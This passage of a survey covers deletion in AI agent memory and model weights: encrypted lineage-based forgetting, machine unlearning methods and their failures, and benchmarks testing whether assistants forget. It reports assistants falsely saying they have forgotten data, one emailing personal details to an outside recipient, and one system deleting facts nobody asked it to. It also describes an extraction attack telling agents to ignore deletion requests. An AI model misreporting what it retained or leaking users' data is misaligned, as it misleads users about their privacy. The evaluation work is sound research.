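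The term F(S, R) gives the summary its own puncture point. If the summary is wrong but Alice wants to keep her message, the system punctures S at R. This erases the summary and the profile entry but leaves M readable.

An operator with one key per item could get a similar result by destroying the key of every descendant listed in the lineage record. But a crash halfway through, or a damaged record, could leave a descendant readable. In Linera, losing the record of a summary's parents makes the summary unreadable, because the system needs the parents to compute its key. Each ciphertext is also tied to its list of parents, so decryption fails if an attacker with access to the files changes the list.

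In the experiments with agents, Linera stores embeddings in encrypted groups of up to 64. Each group's key depends on the keys of all its members. Before a puncture, the system decrypts any group that contains an item to be forgotten. After the puncture, it writes a new version of the group without that item. Old versions of the group in backups become unreadable. If the computer crashes between these steps, the system can recompute the surviving embeddings from their text.

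Older backups keep their value after a puncture, since the new secret still decrypts every message and memory that doesn't descend from M.

### The security definition

Ameur and colleagues define security as a game between an attacker and the memory system. The attacker chooses what the system stores and each item's parents. The attacker also sees the whole lineage graph and all the ciphertext ever written, including deleted and overwritten versions.

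For some items, the attacker submits two texts of equal length. A hidden coin toss determines whether the system stores the first text for all of these items or the second. The attacker then chooses which items the system forgets, but every item submitted with two texts must be forgotten or descend from a forgotten item. Finally, the attacker receives the current secret and guesses the result of the coin toss. The system is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than chance.

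Item keys fail this test because the attacker can store a message, store a test item as the message's summary, have the system forget the message, and still read the summary with the key that survives. Period keys fail in the same way.

The proof for Linera treats its hash functions as perfectly random. Under that assumption, an attacker who ran each function 2⁶⁴ times against a system with about a billion keys and a billion forgotten items would gain an advantage below 2⁻¹⁵⁵ from guessing a hidden value. Any greater advantage would require breaking the cipher. A second proof avoids the assumption, but it covers a variant that uses separate keys for encrypting an item and for computing its descendants' keys. The tested software uses one key for both.

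The definition guarantees that nobody can read the descendants the system recorded. Only the sound lineage rule ensures that the recorded descendants include everything the message influenced.

### Canaries recovered with the files and current keys

When the researchers compared the two lineage rules on 71 canaries, with a 7-billion-parameter model writing the memories, they also tested logical deletion and simpler encryption. The table shows how many canaries an attacker with every file and all the current keys recovered, at least in part:

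| Method | Memories written from whole sessions | Memories written from four-turn windows |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deletion | 70 | 70 |
| One key per item or per period | 67 | 69 |
| Linera, attributed rule | 13 | 0 |
| Linera, sound rule | 0 | 0 |

All 67 canaries in the second row came from text the model had written. In the run with a smaller model and 35 canaries, the number of secrets in the raw files fell from 35 to none with item keys, and the number the attacker could identify from vectors fell from 26 to eight. Those eight came from the vectors of surviving memories. Encryption had made the leftovers on disk unreadable, but not the copies the model had written.

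The zeros for the sound rule follow from the proof, so the test mainly checks that the software works as designed and that the other methods fail on memories written by real models. The canaries came from only four sentence templates. An attacker looking for something less specific than a number might do better or worse against the weaker methods.

The researchers also connected Linera to mem0 with about 140 lines of code and repeated the test in which mem0's ordinary delete function had left three secrets on disk. The attacker found none of them. The connecting code had to keep mem0's change history in working memory only, because mem0 would otherwise have saved it unencrypted. Only one of the 11 memories survived, because mem0's long prompts give each memory many parents.

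### Time and storage

Linera's overhead depends mostly on how the agent writes its memories. It was measured on artificial data with two kinds of lineage. In short lineage, the agent writes memories only from messages, while in long lineage it also reads earlier memories to write new ones.

| Measurement | 100,006 items, short lineage | 100,006 items, long lineage | 1,000,029 items, short lineage |
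|---|---|---|---|
| Write one item | 0.19 ms | 0.16 ms | 0.28 ms |
| Read one item | 0.17 ms | 1.36 ms | 0.16 ms |
| Search | 28 ms | 30 ms | 326 ms |
| Forget one message | 7 ms | 60 ms | 9 ms |
| Descendants of a forgotten message (median) | 9 | 13,023 | 9 |
| Size of the secret after 100 requests | 95.9 KiB | 95.2 KiB | 95.4 KiB |
| Encrypt everything under a new secret | 5.1 s | 2.9 s | 59.9 s |
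| Database size | 178 MiB | 177 MiB | 1,775 MiB |

Except for search, these times are negligible compared with the language model's, since the model took an hour and a half to write the memories in one experiment. To search, Linera compares the query with every vector, so the time grows in proportion to the number of items. A third of a second is slow for a single user's search. The researchers suggest building a faster index inside each encrypted group, but they didn't test one.

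The database takes up about 1.9 kilobytes per item. An embedding of 384 numbers, at the usual four bytes each, accounts for roughly 1.5 kilobytes of that, so encryption adds little to the size.

The secret grows by about one kilobyte with each request, because every puncture leaves more numbers to keep. The operator can reduce it to a single number again by encrypting all the surviving items under a new secret. Destroying the old secret makes earlier backups entirely unreadable, so the operator also needs to make a new backup.

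### What Linera doesn't protect

The security definition assumes that the attacker never saw the version of the secret from before the request. If the nightly backup includes the secret as well as the encrypted data, anyone with that backup can compute the key to Alice's message. But an operator with no spare copy of the secret could lose the agent's entire memory in one disk failure. Linera saves each new version of the secret as a file that replaces the old one, but the old file's bytes may remain on an ordinary disk. The secret is small enough to keep in a hardware security module, a device built to guard keys, as Ameur and colleagues suggest. An operator that wants a spare could use two such devices and puncture the secret in both.

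After a request, the operator can show that the current secret doesn't produce the key to the message, but Alice can't check that nobody kept an older version of the secret. Ameur and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the operator can show that no key exists anywhere. A court order to preserve data may even forbid the operator to destroy the key.

Destroying a key, like other ways of deleting stored data, doesn't affect readable text that left the system before the deletion request, a second message in which Alice repeated the code, or the weights of a model already trained on her conversations.

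While the agent is running, the computer's working memory contains decrypted text, keys and embeddings. Linera removes the keys for forgotten items from its cache, but the proof doesn't cover an attacker who can read the working memory at the moment of deletion.

Some information about forgotten items also stays visible on disk. Linera stores the lineage graph unencrypted because it needs the list of parents before it can decrypt anything, and each item's size and creation time are visible. Someone with the files could learn that Alice sent a short message on Monday evening and that nine memories descended from it, but not what any of them contained. Hiding the graph would require encrypting it under keys that the system can also destroy, which is left for later work.

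Linera also depends on a complete record of what the model read. If the agent reads stored notes with a tool that bypasses Linera and then summarizes them, the summary's key won't depend on the notes' keys, so the summary will stay readable after the system erases the notes.

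## Removing data from model weights

Destroying the key to Alice's message has no effect on a model that has already trained on it. During training, each batch of text slightly changes billions of weights, and later changes build on earlier ones. Even if the model can repeat the door code, the code isn't stored in one place in the weights where an operator could find and overwrite it.

### When an agent's data reaches the weights

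Many agents use a model whose weights stay fixed while they work. Ding and colleagues point out that such an agent can still adapt by saving its experience and reusing it later. If the model never trained on Alice's conversations, making the agent forget her door code only requires deleting it from storage.

The code can end up in a later model's weights if the provider trains that model on stored chats. All users share that model, so removing one message from its weights means changing the model for everyone.

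A company may also fine-tune a model for one user by training it further on that person's data. It can store the changes in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software loads alongside the main model. If the company trained the adapter only on Alice's data, deleting it removes everything the extra training added. To remove only the door code, the company can replace the adapter with one trained on the rest of her data.

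Some models update their weights as they run, which researchers call test-time learning. A user's message can then affect the weights before the user can delete it. To undo this, the operator would have to restore weights saved before the message and repeat the later updates without it.

### Retraining one part of a model

Training involves randomness, such as the order of the examples, so the same data can produce many different models. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore define an item as unlearned when training on it and then removing it produces each possible model with the same probability as training without it. Retraining from scratch without the item meets this definition but takes a lot of computation.

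SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training reduces the retraining needed to delete data. A company splits its training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each. To answer a question, the system combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote. Each message is in only one shard, so when a user deletes a message, the company retrains only that shard's model.

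Suppose a company has N = 1,000,000 conversations in S = 20 shards and collects K deletion requests, which fall on the shards at random. Each shard escapes them all with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. On average, the company then has to retrain on

N × [1 − (1 − 1/S)^K] − K

conversations:

| Deletion requests | Shards to retrain, on average | Conversations to process | Share of full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
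| 1 | 1 | 49,999 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 401,253 | 40% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 641,494 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 953,870 | 95% |

The saving almost disappears at three requests per shard. The saving also depends on keeping each user's data together. If Alice's conversations were spread over all 20 shards, closing her account would require retraining every model.

Slicing reduces the work further. The company adds each shard's data in stages and saves the weights after each one. If the door code was added in stage 40 of 50, retraining can start from the weights saved after stage 39. For a single request, this reduces the average work by only about a third, because the later stages train on all the data added so far and take the longest. With 20 shards and 50 stages, the company also has to store 1,000 sets of weights.

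Bourtoule and colleagues tested this arrangement on classification tasks. It was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 requests on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on pictures of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of pictures with 1,000 categories, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and the correct label was among the model's top five guesses 19.45 percentage points less often.

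When the researchers started from a model trained on public data and used ten shards only for the later training on a new task, the loss in top-five accuracy fell below one point. A company could similarly start from a language model that had never trained on user chats and shard only the chats, although these experiments don't show how well that would work.

A developer can't apply SISA to a model it has already trained in the ordinary way. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives Llama 3 405B as an example and adds that such methods are very expensive for models of that size.

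Exact unlearning also has weaknesses that retraining can't fix. SISA's guarantee covers only deletion requests that don't depend on the models the company has published, but someone might ask for deletion because a published model revealed something about them. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) extends the guarantee to such requests by choosing the shards independently of one another. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that for some tasks, even perfect retraining lets an attacker who controls a few participants reconstruct nearly all the training data, so deleting one person's data can leave other people's exposed.

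### Certified removal

A company may accept a model that is nearly indistinguishable from a retrained one, if it can prove how large the difference could be. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, call this certified removal. Let A be the training method, D the dataset, x the item to remove and M the removal method. For every set T of possible models, the definition requires

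e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D without x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε

The numerator is the probability that training with x and then removing it gives a model in T. The denominator is the probability that training without x gives a model in T.

For example, T could be the set of all models that complete "Alice's door code is" with 74200. Suppose training without her message produces such a model 1% of the time. If ε (epsilon) is 0.1, the probability of getting such a model after removal must be between 0.90% and 1.11%. If ε is 3, it could be as high as 20%, which is a much weaker guarantee. An ε of zero means exact unlearning.

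The looser version of the definition adds a small allowance, δ (delta):

P(after removal) ≤ e^ε × P(trained without x) + δ

The same limit must hold with the two probabilities swapped. δ is roughly the chance that the limit set by ε fails. In the example, where ε = 0.1, setting δ to 0.001 raises the upper limit from 1.11% to 1.21%.

Showing that the weights are close to those of a model retrained without the data isn't enough to prove removal, because a small difference can still reveal the data. Guo and colleagues describe a simple model in which one weight is zero unless a particular item was in the training data. If removal leaves that weight at 0.0001, it still reveals that the item was there.

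"Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models" describes a method for linear models, which make predictions from a weighted sum of the inputs. The method estimates how the best weights would change without the deleted item and makes that change in one step. The small remaining error could still reveal something about the item, so the company training the model hides it with random noise added during the original training. The bound on the error grows with each removal, so a company that sets a fixed limit on it eventually has to retrain the model.

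Differential privacy, which limits each item's influence during training, also satisfies the definition, but Guo and colleagues note that most models trained this way lose considerable accuracy. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), most theoretical work covers settings simpler than large language models, and researchers still understand little about which unlearning methods they could certify.

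### Approximate unlearning and the failures of 2024

For language models, researchers mostly use approximate methods, which adjust the existing weights without proving how close the result is to a retrained model. They start with a forget set, the text to remove, and a retain set, text the model should still handle well. Training then minimises

forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss is high when the model can still reproduce the text in the forget set, the retain loss is high when it does badly on the retain set, and α balances the two. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set, which makes the model less likely to produce that text. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the same text as an answer the model should avoid.

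Tests in 2024 showed that unlearning methods often hid knowledge without removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. Models that had unlearned news articles or Harry Potter novels while preserving their other abilities retained on average 21% of the target knowledge before quantisation and 83% after quantisation to 4 bits.

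The researchers attribute this to the small changes that unlearning makes to the weights. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 1. With 4 bits, the software rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of 0.125. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.30 to 0.29, both values round to 0.25 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, they round to 0.297 and 0.289, so the change survives. Larger changes survive rounding better, but they damage the model's other abilities.

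Brief retraining, known as a relearning attack, can also bring knowledge back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger in which more than 88% of the supposedly removed knowledge returned. Fine-tuning a model for an unrelated task can undo the unlearning by accident.

### Results from 2026

Newer methods resist quantisation better, but not consistently. *TULIP* (2026) changes the model at the layers where it starts to form the unwanted answer. The method held up at 8 bits but weakened at 4. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026), which changes only selected layers, likewise found that models generally retained more of the data meant to be removed at 4 bits than at 8.

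*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) had mixed results after quantisation to 4 bits. The score for remaining knowledge rose from 19.4 to 28.8 on news articles but fell from 30.9 to 25.5 on the Harry Potter novels, so quantisation can evidently destroy knowledge as well as restore it. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compared 150 unlearned models and also found that many scored lower on some measures of remembered text after quantisation.

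*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) presents the defence with the best results against relearning. The paper argues that earlier methods change the wrong internal patterns in a model. The strongest patterns in a text about viruses represent broad vocabulary, such as "virus" and "outbreaks", and also appear in harmless text. Changing them damages the model, and an attacker who retrains it on similar text mostly changes the same patterns back. Weaker patterns represent details, such as a particular virus strain.

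RepSelect calculates the change that would make the model forget, reduces the part that affects the strongest patterns, and applies the result in a single update. About 6% of its measured change fell in the 50 strongest patterns, compared with 33% to 41% for earlier methods and 34% for an attacker.

RepSelect was tested on three models with up to 15.7 billion parameters and on five kinds of content: hazardous biology, hacking, facts about real people, animal abuse and flattery. The tests then simulated an attacker by training each model on related material for ten rounds, and recorded the attacker's best result. RepSelect's reduction in the probability of unwanted answers, measured against the original model, was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best earlier method. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed within 1 to 2% of the original model's.

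RepSelect also withstood prompts containing five examples of the forgotten material. On biology questions, one model answered 0.1% correctly after RepSelect, 51.1% after NPO and 51.7% with no unlearning.

This is strong evidence that unlearning doesn't have to be as fragile as it was in 2024. But the protection varied with the content. After retraining, the probability of each token in answers about animal abuse was only 13% lower than in the original model. The researchers point out that such reductions multiply, so a 50-token answer keeps about 0.1% of its original probability (0.87⁵⁰). A short secret is protected much less, since a five-token door code would keep about 50% (0.87⁵).

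RepSelect did better on factual knowledge, but the experiments didn't test removing a private detail from a single conversation. An attacker who knew how the method works did worse than one who just retrained the model. That is encouraging, although someone may still design a better attack. RepSelect also comes with no proof that the resulting model resembles one that never saw the data.

### Removal, suppression and the law

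Even perfect removal wouldn't achieve everything that people expect of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues, a group of 37 specialists in machine learning, law and policy, argue that people confuse two aims when they talk about unlearning. One is removal, which ends the targeted training data's influence on the weights, and the other is suppression, which keeps the model from producing certain outputs. A legal duty may require either, both or neither.

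Removing information from a model's weights doesn't guarantee that the model won't output it. A model can produce a phone number that wasn't in its training data by following the patterns of other numbers. It can also infer someone's health from a few details in the prompt and what it learned about similar people. Agents make this problem worse. If the model has unlearned Alice's door code but a daily summary containing it enters the prompt, the model can still use the code.

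Suppressing information in a model's outputs doesn't guarantee its removal, since it can remain in the weights. An operator who uses a filter to block the information may even have to keep it for the filter to work.

Which aim matters depends on the complaint. If a company trained on Alice's chats without her consent, suppressing some answers doesn't address that. If she fears that strangers will learn her code, retraining doesn't help if the new model can still reveal it. The company must also decide which data to remove. Training sets are seldom organised by person, and the code might appear in Ben's chats as well as hers.

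Bogen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is useful but can't ensure compliance on its own. They suggest that courts and regulators should decide what counts as a reasonable effort for each purpose, and judge a company by the steps it took rather than by whether a model ever produces the information again. They also thought unlearning was unlikely to improve much soon.

RepSelect is the best reply to that prediction, although it was written in response to other researchers, who doubted that unlearning could withstand attacks. Replies to the legal argument are weaker. Sondej and colleagues call removing such content a "hard compliance requirement" in many settings and cite Article 17 of the GDPR, but they don't explain why passing their tests would satisfy that article. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues,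 2026) begins by stating that unlearning "ensures LLM compliance", then explains that quantisation can substantially weaken unlearning. By contrast, *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) supports part of the critique, arguing that existing methods conflict with the original definition of unlearning.

The critique is therefore still convincing about the law, though robust suppression could have some legal value. The EDPB asks how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from a model, and tests like those in RepSelect are relevant to that question. They would be less relevant if a regulator ordered a company to erase unlawfully used data or delete the model.

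### Forgetting in weights and memory together

If an agent's model has trained on user data, the same information can be in both its weights and its external memory. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how information removed from one can return from the other, which it calls backflow. If the operator deletes Alice's code only from memory, the model may produce it from its weights, and the agent may save it again. If the operator removes it only from the weights, the agent can retrieve it from memory, and later training can put it back into the weights.

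Synchronized Backflow Unlearning starts with the memory so that the deleted text can't influence the change to the weights. It puts the chosen items on a blocklist, traces the summaries and other items derived from them, and deletes or updates them. It then trains the model to respond to questions about the deleted items like a model with random weights, while still answering other questions correctly.

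Wang and colleagues tested it on an 8-billion-parameter medical model with a memory of 2,000 entries. They had the agent forget 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They also measured how well an attacker could tell whether a question had been in the training data, where 0.5 means the attacker is only guessing:

| What the method changed | Correct on forgotten questions | Correct on unseen questions | Attacker's score |
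|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Changing both gave the attacker the least information, but accuracy on the forgotten questions fell to 73%. Exact unlearning would probably have left it at about 91%, the model's accuracy on unseen questions, because the resulting model would never have trained on the forgotten ones. The method instead suppresses the model's performance on those questions, and an unusually poor answer could itself be a sign that someone had asked for a deletion.

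The evidence for treating weights and memory together is also uneven. On another set of exam questions, rebuilding the memory without changing the weights worked almost the same as the joint method. Accuracy on forgotten questions was 72.0% with the rebuild alone and 71.3% with the joint method, and the attacker scores were 0.502 and 0.500, respectively.

For Alice, the treatment of summaries is a bigger concern. Under the formal definition, deleting an item also removes everything derived from it, but the described procedure keeps derived items that also have other sources. A daily summary based on her door-code message and ten others could therefore still contain the code after her message is deleted. The main experiments used exam questions instead of personal secrets, and didn't include relearning or quantisation.

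Backflow is still a risk for any operator that trains a model on its agents' memories, but a frozen model that was never trained on the data has none of it in its weights to flow back.

### Keeping working data out of training

The simplest way to protect working data is to exclude it from training. A general model gains nothing useful from Alice's door code, and once the code has influenced the weights, removing it is expensive or uncertain. To learn from how the agent arranged the delivery, the operator can train on a version of the record without the code, names and address.

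Deleting a record is easy before training starts, because the dataset is still an ordinary collection of records. An operator can therefore wait until a task has ended and its working data has expired before selecting any training data. It should check again for new deletion requests just before training begins. It also needs to record which conversations went into each model, because otherwise it can't tell Alice whether her message was among them.

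If a product has to learn from a user's data, a separate adapter for each user keeps later deletions manageable. For a shared model, the operator can keep a base model that has never seen user chats and regularly repeat the later training without the deleted chats. Each new version has to start from that base, because a version that starts from last month's model inherits whatever that model learned from the deleted chats.

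## Testing whether a deletion worked

The simplest way for Alice to check whether her agent has forgotten her door code is to ask for it. If the agent says it doesn't know the code, the operator may have deleted it. But the agent might also have the code and refuse to share it, its search might have missed the record, or it might never have saved the code. A correct answer doesn't always show that the agent still has a record, either. An agent that says Alice is married could have guessed, or inferred it from a message about an anniversary.

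An agent's answer also depends on how the question is worded. When Jarin and colleagues asked Copilot whether it remembered an invented user's birth date, it denied storing one but disclosed the date in response to a different prompt. An agent's claim to have forgotten something is also unreliable, since Ohrimenko found that models kept information they said they had forgotten.

### Canaries and control accounts

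Canaries largely rule out guessing, since an agent is very unlikely to produce a random five-digit code it has never seen. But a canary alone can't show whether the agent stored the secret, so the tester also needs other accounts for comparison.

Suppose a tester opens three accounts and has the same conversations in each, except that accounts A and B receive a door code and account C gets a neutral remark instead. The tester then has the code deleted from account A only, and asks all three for it:

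| A: told, then deleted | B: told and kept | C: never told | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | Code | No code | The deletion stopped the agent from revealing the code in this test |
| Code | Code | No code | The code survived the deletion |
| No code | No code | No code | Unclear; the agent may never have saved the code, or may refuse to share it |
| Code | Code | Code | The agent guessed, the question gave the code away, or the accounts share data |

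*AfterDeleteBench* compared agents like A and C in its tests of deleted messages, and this comparison ruled out guessing. But Saleh and colleagues had no agent like B, so they couldn't measure how much of the normally available information the deletion had removed.

Account B also reveals systems that only appear to forget. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for agent memory, points out that a system that stores nothing easily meets several privacy requirements but is useless as a memory.

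### Requests in ordinary language

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, compared agents like A and B. Their benchmark, BEMULA, has 50 invented dialogues, each spread over several sessions, with 135 requests to forget something. In the control version of each dialogue, small talk replaces the requests and the assistant's replies to them. The requests are of six types:

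| What the user asks the agent to forget | Example | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | A medical examination in December 2024 | 32 |
| Several facts | A plan to study nursing and a favourite cycling route | 23 |
| A whole category | All financial information | 26 |
| An inference | How long the user has lived at their address, which they never stated | 13 |
| A period | Everything around June 2024 | 20 |
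| An outdated fact, with a replacement | A liking for Thai, Mexican and vegetarian restaurants, now replaced by Italian | 21 |

After the dialogue, each system answers five suites of questions:

- **Retention** questions check that the system stored the fact in the control version.
- **Efficacy** questions ask for the same fact after the request to forget it.
- **Preservation** questions ask about three facts that the user didn't ask to forget.
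- **Relearning** questions check whether the system can learn a new fact of the same kind.
- **Attack** questions try to extract the forgotten fact in five ways, including role play, yes-or-no guesses and an instruction to ignore earlier deletion requests.

A system passes a request only if it correctly answers every question about that request and all three preservation questions for the dialogue. For a request about one fact, that usually means 11 questions in total. A system with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would pass only about 31% of such requests (0.9¹¹).

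Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems with up to three language models. They also tested a model that had the entire conversation in its prompt. The best system passed two of the 135 requests, or 1.5%. These are the results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model that produced that result:

| System | Retention | Efficacy | Preservation | Relearning | Attack | Requests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
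| LangMem | 92.0% | 40.6% | 74.0% | 89.5% | 35.7% | 1.5% |
| SimpleMem | 90.6% | 17.9% | 84.7% | 90.4% | 20.0% | 0.7% |
| A-MEM | 73.2% | 29.5% | 54.0% | 93.0% | 21.2% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 87.9% | 17.0% | 86.7% | 71.1% | 12.6% | 0% |
| LightMem | 94.6% | 12.9% | 94.0% | 82.5% | 10.4% | 0% |
| Simple search of past messages | 72.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% | 71.1% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Entire conversation in the prompt | 75.0% | 53.6% | 46.0% | 100% | 32.9% | 0.7% |

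Most failures came from the efficacy and attack suites. The systems had usually stored the fact and could still reveal it after the deletion request. Replacement requests appeared to work much better, with at least 61.9% efficacy for every system on the two stronger models. But the old value often remained in memory, and no system scored above 30.5% when an attacker asked for it.

Some systems failed on facts they should have kept. With GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget, such as the user's street address, and scored only 20% on preservation. The DeepSeek model with the entire conversation in its prompt couldn't delete anything, but in 66 of its 81 preservation failures, it replied that it didn't have the information.

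An attack counts as resisted only if it worked on the control version and failed after the request. This rule denies credit to a system that never stored the fact, but it also penalizes a system when an attack fails on both versions. Xie and colleagues conclude that LangMem leaked the fact in roughly two thirds of attacks, so that figure may be too high. The rule also lowers the pass rate, because even a perfect deletion fails if one of the attacks didn't work on the control version. The efficacy scores are therefore stronger evidence than the attack scores that the systems don't forget.

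The systems received each deletion request as an ordinary message. The researchers never called a delete function, even though mem0 has one, so the results also don't measure deletion through an interface. Several systems had no way to act on the request. The simple search system, for example, stored it alongside the fact the user wanted deleted. Only LangMem could remove stored notes during a conversation, and the researchers had to turn that feature on.

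BEMULA therefore shows what can happen when Alice types "forget my door code" and the software doesn't turn her message into a delete command. In each dialogue, the assistant was scripted to reply that it had forgotten the information, regardless of what the memory system had done. If Alice uses a delete button instead, the operator has to test that deletion separately and check for copies left on disk.

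### Five commercial assistants

Jarin and colleagues' FORGETMENOT study tested deletion through the controls companies give users. In June and July 2026, the researchers ran about 3,800 sessions with free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. They invented two people and gave each 83 personal attributes, such as a medical condition, an income and a home address.

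Some accounts received these details in ordinary conversations, without a request to remember them. The researchers then deleted the chat history and kept the saved memories. They counted an attribute as stored if it appeared on the assistant's memory page or in an answer to a direct question. The table shows the share of the 83 attributes:

| Assistant | Stored without a request | Visible on the memory page | Revealed by questions about each attribute |
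|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 71.1% |
| Replika | 59% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 34.9% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 30.1% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 25.3% |
| Average | 48.9% | 20.7% | 41.9% |

The study reports a gap of about 20% between visible and stored memory, meaning percentage points. On average, the memory page showed about half as many attributes as the specific questions revealed. A user who checked only that page could easily miss something they wanted to delete.

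Other accounts received the details in pasted text that contained words such as "remember", followed by a request to summarise or rewrite it. This raised the share of attributes that Copilot stored from 39.8% to 65.1%, and the share that Claude stored from 31.3% to 47.0%. Someone who pastes in an old email can therefore add details to an assistant's memory by accident.

The researchers then deleted both the chats and the saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. They used direct questions as well as adversarial ones, which created a sense of urgency or set a task that required the information. The table shows how often the answers revealed the correct attribute:

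| Assistant | Ordinary chats, direct | Ordinary chats, adversarial | Pasted text, direct | Pasted text, adversarial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 6.4% | 28.3% | 9.9% | 17.8% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 12.1% | 17.8% | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 13.7% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 0.0% | 2.9% | 7.9% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 0.3% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.1% |

These percentages are shares of answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the shares of attributes in the previous table. In the Copilot accounts with ordinary chats, deleting the saved memories reduced disclosures in response to direct questions only from 24.8% to 23.8%, but in those with pasted text it reduced them from 33.3% to 1.9%. The deletion may have failed or been delayed in some accounts, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

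The study has no accounts like C, which never received the details, so it didn't measure lucky guesses. The researchers made the invented details unusual and used an older language model, GPT-2, to check that the details were hard to predict. This approach works well for a passport number, but less well for attributes with few possible values, such as gender and marital status, which are easier to guess. An adversarial prompt that demands an immediate answer may also encourage guessing.

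Guessing can't plausibly explain the largest figures, because ChatGPT still revealed details such as ulcerative colitis and an estrangement from the invented user's parents after deletion. The smallest figures are much less certain. The language model that graded the answers agreed with human graders 99% of the time, so its errors alone could account for Claude's 0.6% and 0.3%. Claude's 2.1% mean comes mostly from the accounts with pasted text, and without a control we can't tell how much of it is guessing. The study's conclusion that all five assistants leaked after deletion is therefore well supported for ChatGPT and Replika, but less well supported for Claude and Gemini.

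Gemini's result is also limited because its option to delete all memories wasn't available during the study, so the researchers could only follow Google's alternative instructions for deleting its activity history. The 48-hour wait was also short for ChatGPT, because OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days for some deletions. Information was still available after two days, but the test didn't run long enough to establish whether it would have been after a month.

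### Secrets that other records reveal

Deleting a statement may not be enough if other records imply it. If Alice deletes her message about Ben's chemotherapy, the agent might still have notes about a cancelled flight, a weekly hospital appointment and a lift home from the oncology ward. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 456 invented secrets in long conversations. Each secret could be worked out from several combinations of other messages, but not from any single message.

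They measured recovery in two ways. Native recovery is how often the model answers correctly using the memory system's own search. Residual recovery is how often the same model answers correctly when it receives every surviving record connected to the secret. In a check without any memory, the model got none of the answers right, so guessing doesn't explain the results. These are the ranges across five memory systems and four models:

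| What the software deleted | Native recovery | Residual recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The messages that stated the secret, and anything derived from them | 17% to 77% | 85% to 99% |
| The same, plus ten related messages chosen by a language model | 4% to 33% | 39% to 76% |

The share of residual recovery that the system's own search misses is

hidden risk = (residual recovery − native recovery) / residual recovery

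In one configuration, native recovery was 4.2% and residual recovery was 54.2%, so the hidden risk was 92%. Someone who tested this agent only by asking it questions would conclude that it had forgotten almost everything. Someone who used a better search tool or read the records could still work out more than half of the secrets.

Residual recovery is a demanding test because the model is given exactly the records it needs, whereas a real attacker would have to find them among thousands of messages. The researchers also designed the secrets to be recoverable from other messages, and it is unknown how often this is possible in real conversations. A random door code is much safer from this kind of recovery than a diagnosis, since hardly anything else Alice says would imply the digits 74200.

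### Mistakes that hide or cause a leak

Faulty grading can hide a leak. Saleh and colleagues asked two models to answer in one format, but the grading software looked for another, so it found no recovered secrets for either model. In the main set of tests, the secret actually appeared in 77 of 104 replies from one model and 78 of 104 from the other. Testers should keep the full replies and search them for the secret as well.

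A deletion test also needs to check the agent's actions. After Yao and colleagues deleted a stored record, 98% of the leaks on one test of tool use were in the instructions that the agent passed to its tools rather than in its replies. FORGETMENOT shows that memories can also leak through emails. With memory still on, Gemini wrote to an outside recipient and included personal attributes that didn't appear in the current conversation. Of the 83 attributes, 59 leaked at least once.

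Asking about a secret can also put it back into memory. In one of Saleh and colleagues' tests, a model revealed 76 deleted secrets. In a new session, it repeated 64 of the secrets if the software hadn't saved its earlier answers, and all 76 if it had. The effect was smaller or absent with two other models, but a tester should still prevent the agent from saving anything during questioning.

If a secret does turn up, the answer alone doesn't show where it came from. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) study models that keep facts in a separate database. They point out that an overall score can't show whether a deleted fact survived in the weights or came from another record. To find the source, the operator can ask again with the memory disconnected. If the model still gives the secret, it is probably in the model's weights or elsewhere in its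 input.

### Receipts, storage inspection and outside audits

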